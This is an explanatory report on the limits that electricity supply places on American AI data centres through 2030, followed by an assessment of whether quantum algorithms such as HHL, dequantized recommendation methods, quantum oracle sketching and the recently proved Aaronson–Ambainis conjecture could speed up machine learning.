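Over five years, such a site uses 43.8 billion kilowatt-hours. Dividing the $4–10 billion by that amount gives 9–23 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner should be willing to pay that much on top of a normal price of 8 cents, for five years, to start one year sooner. (This ignores discounting, and rents would fall if many sites got power at once.)

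A gas plant looks cheap by comparison. An executive at the investment firm Carlyle, quoted in Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*, said building one now costs over $3,000 per kilowatt, up from about $1,000 a decade ago. At $3,000 per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt plant costs $3 billion, which the owner would recover if the plant let the data centre open four to nine months earlier. So it made sense for xAI to rent portable gas generators for its data centre in Memphis, even though their electricity is much more expensive than a large power plant's.

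### How much power AI needs

AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single data centre's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power at the largest site therefore grows 2.3x a year and computing 3.3x, which implies that computing per watt improves by a little over 40% a year. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year.

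The ten-month doubling probably can't last until the end of the decade. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had reached 618 megawatts by September 2026. Five more doublings from there would produce a 20-gigawatt data centre by late 2030, while the largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts.

Projections for the whole country are less extreme. Ostrovsky reports that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. Anthropic forecast in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Some estimates for 2030 are as high as 250 gigawatts, though at $30 billion per gigawatt the data centres alone would cost $7.5 trillion.

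AI progress would slow if the supply of power fell behind demand. If the computing power of the chips sold grows 2.5x a year and their energy efficiency improves 1.4x a year, the electricity they need grows about 1.8x a year. If the supply of power to AI grew only 1.3x a year, usable computing power would grow 1.8x a year instead of 2.5x. With algorithms improving 3x a year, effective compute would grow 5.5x a year instead of 7.5x. After three years, AI would be almost six months behind where it would otherwise have been, and the gap would still be widening.

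### Connections, turbines and transformers

A large technology company can design and build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, according to *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, an economist's article in Knowledge Problem. Most of the equipment that connects the data centre to a power supply takes longer.

Before a power plant or a large customer can join the grid, the operator has to study how it would change the flow of electricity and whether the grid needs upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the median wait for a new power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Operators handle requests in the order they arrive, so a valuable project can spend years behind one that will never be built. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the think tank CSIS in 2025, found that data centres in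 northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, were waiting up to seven years.

Electrical transformers, which change voltage, are also scarce. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait for one at four or five years, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom. The Information reported that an OpenAI manager had almost considered having the company assemble its own.

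| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 18–24 months | Knowledge Problem |
| Small gas turbine, from order to operation | 18–24 months | Epoch AI |
| Large gas plant, from order to operation | 3–4 years, longer with the current backlog | Epoch AI |
| Large transformer | 2–5 years | Knowledge Problem, NYU DRI |
| Grid connection above 200 megawatts | Over 55 months | Epoch AI |
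| High-voltage transmission line | 7–10 years or more | Knowledge Problem |

Many of these steps can happen at the same time, so a site can't open until the slowest one is finished. A new source of energy doesn't help a site that is waiting for a transmission line. The Information reported that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, had talked of up to 20 buildings at Abilene, but that the grid could supply only eight until new lines were built.

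### The Texas pause

Developers also need permission to build and connect, and paying more doesn't necessarily speed it up. By the summer of 2026, applicants had asked to draw 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand, set on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data-centre projects' power, water, finances and ownership, and paused new connections until it was complete, as Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reported. ERCOT, the grid operator, postponed its first group study of how much power each large project could have, and stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. In September Abbott also told the state's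 environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

The 474 gigawatts overstates how many real projects the pause affected. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT sorted the queue in September, conditionally placing 204 projects (66 gigawatts) in its top tier and excluding 373 projects (302 gigawatts) from the study. The chair of the state's utility commission had already said that much of the demand would never appear.

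The environmental agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, but National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that at the start of December ERCOT had answers from 95% of the projects and planned to finish the audit by 10 December. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, so the restrictions could easily last well into 2027.

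Projects that generate their own electricity and never connect to ERCOT's grid probably fall outside the connection pause, lawyers wrote in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, argues that the projects going ahead in Texas are those with a customer and their own power, such as a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. The pause may therefore leave some developers waiting for gas turbines instead of grid connections.

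Data centres have faced pauses outside Texas too. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, and NYU DRI reports that the utility AEP Ohio paused all new data-centre connections because its grid couldn't support them.

### Whether power is really the bottleneck

CSIS calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing. It says the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough power for the chips they already had, and that developers cared far more about how soon they could get power than about its price.

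Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) instead expects power shortages to add "months — but not years" to construction times. It argues that American power supply hardly grew for decades mainly because demand didn't grow either. Now that demand is rising, AI companies can outbid other buyers, because chips cost them about ten times as much as power. Even if the price of power tripled, it would still cost them much less than the chips.

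Epoch AI and CSIS differ less in their estimates of new gas power than in their conclusions. Epoch AI adds up the production plans of two large turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens, and gets more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines by 2030. But American customers provide only 20–40% of the big makers' revenue. At that share, 40–80 gigawatts would go to the United States, and grid planners would count on about 80% of that at peak demand, or 32–64 gigawatts. CSIS cites official data showing nearly 30 gigawatts of new American gas plants by 2030 and a broader survey showing more than 70. AI would have to compete with other customers for this power.

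CSIS and Epoch AI disagree mainly about spare capacity. Epoch AI says there is plenty, while CSIS says there is effectively none nationally. American power plants' total rated capacity grew by 172 gigawatts between 2010 and 2025, but much of the growth was wind and solar, which planners can't count on when demand peaks, and dependable coal plants closed. Both can be right, because CSIS is describing the hours of peak demand, such as during a summer heatwave, and Epoch AI is describing the rest of the year.

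A data centre could use the spare capacity if it cut its consumption at peak times. Epoch AI cites a study that found the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use, through partial cuts over about 85 hours. Giving up 1% would make room for 126 gigawatts. For the one-gigawatt site, losing 0.25% of its rent would cost about $27 million a year, far less than the $4–10 billion from opening a year sooner. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* notes that even the lowest grade of data centre is expected to run 99.671% of the time. That allows 29 hours of downtime a year, while the 0.25% cut is equivalent to 22 hours of full shutdown.

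Although flexibility is cheap, not everyone uses it, partly because the rules don't reward it. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that markets can already pay power producers to cut their output, but nothing comparable pays large customers to cut their demand. When PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed a scheme that could become compulsory, data centres objected that it singled them out for worse service. Google has agreed to flexible arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried this at close to 76 gigawatts, and Epoch AI concedes that the estimate might be too optimistic.

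NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and blames shortages of power equipment. The investment firm Stonepeak says in *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America* that Microsoft had an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders it couldn't fulfil for lack of power. Stonepeak invests in infrastructure, so it has an interest in calling for more of it, but a backlog of that size would be hard to explain if power were easy to get.

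However, delays seem short at the sites that matter most to frontier AI. The Information had reported that OpenAI's Abilene site should reach 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. Kern writes that six of its eight buildings were ready by September and that Epoch AI estimates the last two came online around 1 November, though Oracle hasn't confirmed that date. That would be a delay of about four months, and power may not explain all of it. Developers have also found ways to move faster. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by using gas turbines.

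A delayed gigawatt also doesn't set AI back by much. If AI's power capacity doubled from 30 gigawatts to 60 during 2026, losing 6 of those 60 would reduce usable computing by 10%. The effective computing power of the whole stock of chips, including gains from better algorithms, grows 7.5x a year, so that loss would be a setback of 19 days.

For 2026, Epoch AI's view fits the evidence better. Power was the main limit for some companies and at many sites, but probably not for the industry as a whole. TSMC still couldn't make enough AI chips in October, and its customers would be unlikely to keep ordering more if they expected to lack the power to run them. Power could be a tighter limit from 2027 to 2030. CSIS estimated in 2025 that a gas plant with turbines ordered that year was unlikely to open before 2030. Epoch AI's argument also depends on money being able to solve the problem, and in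 Texas the governor stopped connections regardless of what developers would pay.

### When new energy technologies could help

A new energy technology helps AI most if it lets developers skip the slowest step in getting power. Cheap power that still needs a transformer and a new transmission line will arrive about as late as ordinary power.

| Technology | Earliest date | Scale by 2030 | Scale by 2035 | Step it could remove |
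|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries, off the grid | About two years after a project starts | Tens of gigawatts | About 80 gigawatts at the 2024 rate of installation | Grid connection; most gas turbines |
| Enhanced geothermal | Pilot already running | Hundreds of megawatts, on companies' plans for 2028 | Up to 40 gigawatts | Gas turbines and pipelines |
| Small reactors | About 2030 | First few units | Start of a significant contribution | Gas turbines; transmission if on site |
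| Fusion | 2028 to early 2030s on companies' own targets | Demonstrations at most | Probably a few plants at most | Gas turbines; transmission if on site |
| Data centres in orbit | Prototypes in 2027 | Negligible | Unknown | Grid, turbines and local permits |

**Solar with batteries** is the only one of these that could supply tens of gigawatts before 2030. Connecting an ordinary solar farm to the grid can take five to seven years, but a data centre with its own panels, batteries and some backup gas generators could avoid that wait. A report cited by Epoch AI estimated that such a site would take around two years to start operating, and that the American Southwest had room for more than 1,000 gigawatts of similar sites.

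At the 2024 rate of installation, solar would add 200 gigawatts of capacity in five years. Epoch AI counts this as 40 gigawatts, a fifth of the total, because panels produce nothing at night and less in poor weather. Running a gigawatt data centre mainly on solar would therefore take about 5 gigawatts of panels, covering 150 square kilometres, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. Enough land is available, but in December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre run mainly on solar.

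**Enhanced geothermal** plants crack hot rock deep underground and pump water through it to collect heat, so they can work in many places without natural hot springs. They run day and night, which suits data centres. Epoch AI thinks they could plausibly add 40 gigawatts by 2035. If AI were using 100 gigawatts and its use doubled every year, it would need another 40 within six months.

**Small reactors** would arrive at about the same time. CSIS expects companies such as Kairos and X-Energy to finish their first ones around 2030, but thinks the designs will need several years of fixes before anyone can build them in large numbers. It expects them to contribute significantly only by the mid-2030s. Reopening closed nuclear plants is quicker. Three candidates, including Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, would together provide about 2.2 gigawatts, but CSIS says owners have dismantled too much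 of the other retired plants to reopen them.

**Fusion** is further away. Helion, an American company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with power from a plant it planned to open in 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems has announced a plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. These are the companies' own targets, and fusion has never powered a grid. Even if both plants opened on time, fusion would hardly affect AI's power supply before the second half of the 2030s, assuming it took as long to go from first plants to large-scale use as CSIS expects small reactors to take. Fusion plants would also need transformers and permits, as other power plants do.

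**Data centres in orbit** would run on nearly constant sunlight, avoiding the grid, turbine makers and local opposition. According to JLW Newsletter's *Energy & AI Infrastructure*, Google plans to launch prototypes in early 2027, but high launch costs and difficult maintenance make large-scale use unlikely soon. The newsletter is a weak source, but the economics support this conclusion. Electricity makes up only about a tenth of a data centre's cost, so the savings from free sunlight can't cover expensive launches. Orbit would make sense only if waits on the ground were so long that companies would pay billions to avoid them.

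### Training one model at many sites

Developers can also avoid the wait for one very large connection by using several smaller ones. Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas plant with 300–800 megawatts of spare capacity. One of the plants, Rock Springs in Maryland, runs so rarely that it produces only 2% of the electricity it could.

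The sites would share the work through data parallelism. Each site keeps a copy of the model and uses its part of a batch of training data to calculate how the model should change. The sites then combine their results over fibre-optic cable and apply the same update to every copy. Google has trained a model across neighbouring data-centre buildings this way, and Nvidia has tested a similar method between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

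This is difficult because the sites have to exchange an enormous amount of data after every batch. Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of text). With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, training takes about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete an update roughly every five seconds.

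Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange of data, so that communication would add no more than 5% to the training time. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel through the network's 4,800 kilometres of fibre, so most of the time is spent sending the data. At 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

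Even that much capacity is affordable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million for laying fibre and the rest for switches. The data centres would cost $90 billion to build, so the network would add less than 1% to the cost.

The design makes it easier to find places with enough power, but it doesn't add generating capacity. It relies on plants that the grid needs at peak times, when the data centres would have to cut back. Because each update needs results from every site, a heatwave in one region could slow all 23 sites unless the software moved the work elsewhere. The network would also have more parts that could fail and would need permits in many states.

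Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find the power, and to link distant sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts. It tested the linked design on a run consisting entirely of pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text), the hardest kind of run to divide between sites. In practice, Epoch AI expects much of the computing to go to generating training data and letting models practise tasks, which is easier to divide.

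## Whether quantum algorithms can speed up machine learning

A better algorithm helps AI even when chips and power are scarce, because developers can do more with the hardware they already have. Quantum computers could run some algorithms that ordinary computers can't run efficiently, which for a few problems would save an enormous amount of computing time. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, for example, would factor large numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer.

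Machine learning has no comparable quantum speedup yet. Researchers proposed quantum neural networks in the mid-1990s, but *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (Chang and Cerezo, 2025) still describes the field's true capabilities as unknown. No known quantum algorithm seems likely to noticeably speed up training or running a large language model. The strongest recent result, from April 2026, saves memory rather than time and applies to much simpler kinds of learning.

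### Why a quantum computer doesn't just try every answer

A bit is either 0 or 1, whereas a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of both, described by two numbers called amplitudes. A group of n qubits has one amplitude for every string of n bits, so 50 qubits have about 10^15. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly, because measuring the qubits destroys the superposition and gives a single string, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size.

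A quantum computer can apply a calculation to every string in a superposition. But measuring the result straight afterwards gives the answer for only one random string, which an ordinary computer could also get by picking a string at random. A quantum algorithm has to make the right answer more likely before the measurement. It can do this because amplitudes can be negative, so different routes to the same string can cancel out, as the crest of one wave fills the trough of another. The algorithm's operations make the wrong answers cancel and the right ones add up, even though nobody knows beforehand which answers are right.

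*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) describes the input to a problem as a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. An ordinary query opens one box, while a quantum query acts on many at once without revealing all their contents.

Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds the only box among N that holds a 1. It starts by giving every box the same amplitude, 1/√N. Each round flips the sign of the right box's amplitude, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. At first, this adds about 2/√N to the right box's amplitude and slightly reduces the others. After about 0.79 × √N rounds, a measurement almost certainly finds the 1. With a million boxes, the algorithm needs 785 queries, while opening the boxes one at a time takes an average of 500,000.

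This is called a quadratic speedup because the number of quantum queries grows with the square root of the number of ordinary ones. Theorists proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do better on this problem, as Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. Shor's algorithm does much better on factoring because it can exploit a hidden repeating pattern in the problem.

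### Loading, calculating and reading out

Much of machine learning is linear algebra, so researchers looked there for a large speedup. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published an algorithm, now called HHL, that solves systems of N linear equations with N unknowns. Fitting a simple statistical model to data can be done by solving such a system. An ordinary computer needs at least N steps just to write down the answer, while HHL's running time can grow with the logarithm of N. For a billion unknowns, the base-2 logarithm is about 30.

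HHL starts by loading b into the amplitudes of a quantum state. A billion numbers fit into 30 qubits, but loading a billion arbitrary numbers takes about a billion operations, which is enough to cancel the speedup. Many proposals therefore assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), a device that would hold the data and look up many entries in superposition. Nobody has built one at a useful scale. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues add in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) that the ordinary processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the problem on their own.

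For a suitable A, any list b is a sum of special lists (eigenvectors), each of which A multiplies by its own factor. Solving the equations means dividing each part of b by its factor. HHL evolves the qubits under A for a controlled time, which records each factor in a spare set of qubits. It then rotates one more qubit by an amount that depends on 1 divided by the factor. If measuring that qubit gives the required result, the amplitudes of the remaining state are proportional to the solution x. Otherwise, the algorithm has to start again.

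The original version takes about log(N) × s² × κ²/ε steps, where s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, ε is the allowed error, and κ is the ratio of the largest stretch factor to the smallest. Later versions reduce the dependence on κ and ε, but the number of steps still grows at least in proportion to κ. If κ grows as fast as N, as it can when the equations are close to having no unique solution, the exponential speedup disappears. A similar problem arises if every entry of A is nonzero, because s then equals N.

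Reading out the solution can also erase the speedup. A measurement gives the position of one entry in x, and recovering all N entries takes at least about N runs. HHL is therefore useful only to someone who wants a summary of the solution, a limit that Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd acknowledged from the beginning. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a power network, where x holds the currents in a huge number of wires and an engineer may want only the total heat in a few critical components.

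### Tang's ordinary algorithm

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm that seemed to avoid the readout problem. It recommends products using a large table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. Customers' tastes tend to follow a fairly small number of types, so a low-rank table (one built from a few underlying patterns) approximates the full table well. The algorithm produces one good recommendation in time that grows with the logarithm of the table's size. One measurement gives one product, so the algorithm doesn't need to read out a customer's whole row.

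Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, tried to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match a quantum algorithm for recommendation systems. In 2018 she instead published an ordinary algorithm that was at most polynomially slower. Finding such an algorithm for a claimed quantum speedup is called dequantization.

Her algorithm uses the memory structure that the quantum algorithm had assumed for loading data. This structure arranges the squares of a row's entries in a tree, where each branching point stores the sum of the squares below it. An ordinary computer can start at the top and choose branches at random in proportion to their sums. It then reaches each entry with a probability proportional to the entry's square, which is the same probability that measuring the quantum state would give.

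Because the table is nearly low-rank, a small sample of rows and columns chosen this way contains most of what matters about the customers' tastes. Tang's algorithm finds the main patterns in this sample, uses them to estimate one customer's preferences, and draws a product from the estimate, all without reading the whole table. Tang and others later extended this approach to several other low-rank problems.

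Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, points out that dequantization leaves a polynomial quantum speedup, sometimes a large one, and that the dequantized algorithms seem slower in practice than ordinary methods that work on the table directly. He has a stake in the matter because he co-invented the quantum algorithm and works for a quantum company, but the observation is fair. Still, a quantum computer would have to beat those faster ordinary methods.

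Dequantization hasn't removed HHL's speedup for sparse tables that aren't low-rank. An ordinary algorithm that could efficiently replace HHL on those tables would also let ordinary computers efficiently simulate every quantum computer, which hardly anyone expects. But nobody has found an important machine-learning problem that fits HHL's conditions at every step. Chang and Cerezo note that the proven gaps between quantum and ordinary learners tend to involve contrived tasks, while dequantization has undone several claims of a quantum advantage on practical problems.

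### Circuits that learn like neural networks

Another approach is to train a quantum circuit much as developers train a neural network. The circuit consists of operations with adjustable settings. An ordinary computer uses the circuit's outputs on some examples to estimate how a small change in each setting would affect the error, then adjusts the settings to reduce it. The circuit can take one example at a time, which avoids loading a whole dataset into a quantum state.

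Most large circuits of this kind are almost impossible to train. A randomly chosen circuit spreads its state over exponentially many amplitudes, and changing any one setting hardly affects the output. Researchers call this a barren plateau. If the variance of the slope halves with each added qubit, a typical slope at 50 qubits is about 3 × 10^-8. Each run of the circuit gives a random result, so detecting a slope that small takes about 10^15 runs. At a million runs a second, measuring the effect of one setting would take 36 years.

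Restricting the circuit can prevent barren plateaus, but often makes it simple enough for an ordinary computer to simulate. Kerenidis gives the example of quantum convolutional networks, which borrow the layered design of image-recognition networks. The quantum networks train well, but later work showed that ordinary computers can effectively simulate them and that their early successes came from easy datasets.

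An ordinary computer may not need to simulate the quantum circuit at all. Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions*, distinguish between working out what one particular circuit does and having an ordinary model that covers the same family of functions. If such a model exists, a developer can train it and skip the circuit. The paper also lists the features that make direct simulation easy. With one standard method, the computation required grows as 4^t, where t is the number of operations of a type that is hard to simulate. Ten such operations are easy to handle (4^10 is about a million), but 50 are far too many.

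Kerenidis proposes a quantum circuit design that he says is both trainable and hard to simulate. At its intended size, evaluating it once on an ordinary computer takes about 10^15 operations, which one H100 chip could do in about a second. With a slightly larger version, even the biggest supercomputers would manage less than one evaluation a second. Training looks slow, however. With 250 qubits, one update needs 100,000 different circuits, and if the unknown constants in his formula are close to 1, each circuit needs roughly a million runs to measure the slope clearly. That makes 10^11 runs per update, or 28 hours at a million runs a second. By comparison, a hypothetical training run across 23 sites described by Epoch AI had to complete 1.8 million updates in 100 days. Kerenidis says that only tests on real data and hardware, not theory, can establish whether such circuits would be useful.

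### How long a job must be for a quadratic speedup to pay

Grover's algorithm avoids many of these problems and applies to almost any search. But error-corrected quantum operations will be far slower than ordinary ones, so its quadratic speedup only saves time on long computations.

Suppose a job takes N queries on ordinary hardware and √N on a quantum computer, and each query costs one operation on either. If ordinary hardware does Rc operations a second and quantum hardware does Rq, the ordinary job takes N/Rc seconds and the quantum job √N/Rq. They are equal when √N = Rc/Rq. Putting this back into either formula gives the break-even time:

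T = Rc / Rq² seconds

The quantum machine wins only on jobs that would take ordinary hardware longer than T.

| Ordinary hardware | Operations a second (Rc) | Break-even at Rq = 10^4 | Break-even at Rq = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 chip | 10^15 | 116 days | 17 minutes |
| 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | 32,000 years | 3 years |

The two quantum speeds are assumptions about future error-corrected machines. Frontier developers use something closer to the second row than to the row with the 17-minute break-even time. At that scale, a quantum computer breaks even only on a job that would take 100,000 chips three years, which is longer than any training run. Splitting a search among M quantum computers divides the break-even time by M, so a developer would need 100,000 of them to get back to 17 minutes.

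Ordinary hardware also keeps improving. If the computing power used for training continues to grow 5x a year, a quantum computer has to become √5 (about 2.2) times faster each year to keep the break-even time the same.

The assumption that a query takes one operation also favors the quantum computer. If each query takes q operations on both machines, the break-even time is q times longer, and queries that involve a neural network can take a very large number of operations.

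If a larger speedup cut the number of queries to N^(1/4), even a quantum computer running 10,000 operations a second would overtake a single H100 after half a second.

### A saving in memory

Zhao and colleagues, who include researchers at Caltech and Google, found a way to load data without QRAM. In their method, quantum oracle sketching, the computer receives random examples one at a time, performs a small operation on its qubits for each, and then discards the example. After enough examples, the combined operations have nearly the same effect as a quantum query to the whole dataset. An algorithm such as HHL can then use these queries as if the data were in a QRAM.

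The method needs a lot of data. Zhao explains in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that the number of examples it needs grows with the square of the number of quantum queries, so ten times as many queries require a hundred times as many examples. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this scaling, which arises because probabilities are the squares of amplitudes.

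The readout uses a technique called classical shadows, which takes measurements that provide a compact summary of the quantum state instead of recovering every amplitude. An ordinary computer can store the summary and use it to make predictions about new examples.

They proved that this works for three tasks:

| Task | Size of the problem | Enough quantum memory | Not enough ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
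| Estimating a property of the solution to linear equations | N unknowns | A power of log N | N^0.99 |
| Sorting items into two classes | N items with D features each | A power of log D | D^0.99 |
| Reducing many features to a few (principal component analysis) | N items with D features each | A power of log D | D^0.99 |

The theorems apply only under certain conditions. The data must be sparse, as when a movie review contains only a few of all possible words. The equations can't be too sensitive to small errors. In classification, the new example must lie clearly on one side of the dividing line. The method for reducing features must start from a rough guess at the answer.

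Within those conditions, the result is stronger than most claims of quantum advantage, which assume that ordinary computers can't solve certain problems quickly. Nobody has proved that assumption, and Zhao and colleagues don't need it. They prove that an ordinary machine with too little memory can't hold enough information about the examples it has seen, however long it calculates.

This is also why the advantage is in memory rather than time. The quantum computer still has to process roughly N examples, and an ordinary computer with enough memory to hold the whole problem could also solve it. Ordinary computers fall far behind in time only when they have too little memory and the data keep changing. amithagar, a commentator on Substack, calls the result compression rather than a speedup, and notes that loading the data takes most of the running time on either kind of machine.

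To estimate how much memory their method saves, Zhao and colleagues simulated it on ordinary computers, using movie reviews and measurements of gene activity in blood cells. The method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits (error-corrected qubits, each built from many unreliable physical ones). Of the ordinary methods they tested, those that process data as it arrives needed about 10,000 times as much memory, and those that store the whole table needed about a million times as much.

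These ratios count one logical qubit as equal to one stored number, though a logical qubit is vastly more expensive. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, over 300 times as much. So at the size tested, the quantum computer would save memory that costs almost nothing.

The saving could matter for much larger problems. A trillion numbers would fill the memory of 50 H100s, which a large company could still afford. The quantum computer would have to perform at least one operation on each example, so a trillion examples would take 12 days at a million operations a second, and repeated queries would require even more examples. The most plausible users are probably projects that produce more data than they can keep, such as the particle colliders and sky surveys that Zhao and colleagues mention.

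It's also unclear how much of the proven gap applies to real data. The theorems show that no ordinary machine with little memory can handle every dataset of the right kind, but one might still do well on movie reviews, which may be easier than the worst case. On the reviews, Zhao and colleagues could only compare their method with particular algorithms, and a better one could narrow the gap, as Tang's did for recommendations.

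### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

A proof published in November 2026 limits how much quantum computers can gain on problems without special structure. Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that he began working on this question around 1999, asking whether quantum computers could have a large advantage on random inputs. He and Andris Ambainis later turned it into a precise conjecture about polynomials.

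The conjecture concerns quantum algorithms that make T queries to a random string of bits and then answer yes or no. If it is right, an ordinary algorithm can estimate the chance of a yes on most strings using a number of queries that is at most a fixed power of T. Exponential savings in queries would then be impossible for yes-or-no questions about typical random inputs. Shor's algorithm is consistent with this because it works on a repeating sequence, and hardly any random sequences repeat.

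The probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes after T queries is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies noticeably from one string to another, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. If so, an ordinary algorithm could read the most influential bit, recalculate the influence of the others, and repeat until the unread bits hardly matter. The best earlier bounds allowed every bit's influence to shrink exponentially as the degree rose, which would have made this process far too slow.

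*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) shows that some bit has an influence of at least (v/d)^7, where v is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree. Turturean, who works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. He states that AI models produced the mathematics. The system had a complete proof by the third day of its run, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026).

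Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the conjecture in 2019 but withdrew it after another mathematician found a serious flaw. The main theorem of the new proof has passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original conjecture, and Infobae reported on 7 November that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

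Several specialists have since worked through the argument. On 10 November Blanc and colleagues, from MIT and Stanford, published an explanation of the proof, which they don't plan to submit to a journal. The same day Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, gave a much shorter proof. They had spent four months on their own approach, with help from ChatGPT, but lacked one ingredient, which they took from Turturean. They proved the special case they needed from scratch. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* relays a TechCrunch report that Aaronson considers the proof correct, though he doesn't fully understand it. The result is very probably right, though no journal has approved it.

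The theorem leaves more room for quantum speedups than the headlines suggested. Turturean's ordinary algorithm needs up to (4T)^8 × ε^-14 × δ^-8 queries, where T is the number of quantum queries, ε is the allowed error and δ is the fraction of strings on which it may fail. For ten quantum queries, with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 7 × 10^34, far more than the length of any real input. Huffstutler and colleagues reduce the bound to roughly T^6 for a closely related version of the problem. A sixth-power speedup would be very valuable, since even a fourth-power speedup would let a quantum computer beat an H100 within a second. Nobody has shown that such speedups exist for useful problems on random data, but the theorem doesn't exclude them.

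The theorem also doesn't apply to search problems, where the answer is a string instead of yes or no. Blanc and colleagues cite a search problem with random inputs on which quantum computers have an exponential advantage. The theorem also covers only the number of queries, not the time spent calculating between them.

Real data aren't uniformly random either. Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* that the conjecture is equivalent to versions in which 1s are more or less common than 0s, so Turturean's proof covers those too. But the bits in these versions are still close to independent, whereas the words in a movie review depend on one another, and a learning algorithm tries to find patterns among them.

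The theorem and quantum oracle sketching are compatible because the theorem limits savings in queries on typical random strings, while oracle sketching saves memory on data that meet strict conditions. Zhao and colleagues build their hardest learning tasks from problems that require exponentially many ordinary queries. When these are yes-or-no problems, the theorem implies that their inputs must be rare among random strings. It is still unknown whether the datasets people care about resemble those rare inputs.

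### What a language model could use

Most of the computation in training a language model is matrix multiplication. If a quantum computer sped this up, reading out the results would cancel much of the gain, because the model needs nearly all the numbers that come out of each layer. The model also applies nonlinear functions between layers, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Quantum operations act linearly on amplitudes, so a quantum version would need extra measurements or repetitions to imitate each of these steps.

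Gradients, the slopes a developer uses to adjust each weight, are even harder to compute on a quantum computer. For an ordinary neural network, backpropagation finds all of them using as much computation as a few runs of the model. The standard method for quantum circuits takes two circuit evaluations per setting, as Kerenidis explains, or two trillion for a model with a trillion settings. HHL could in principle help with training methods that solve a system of equations at every update, but the developer would again need the entire solution, one number for each weight.

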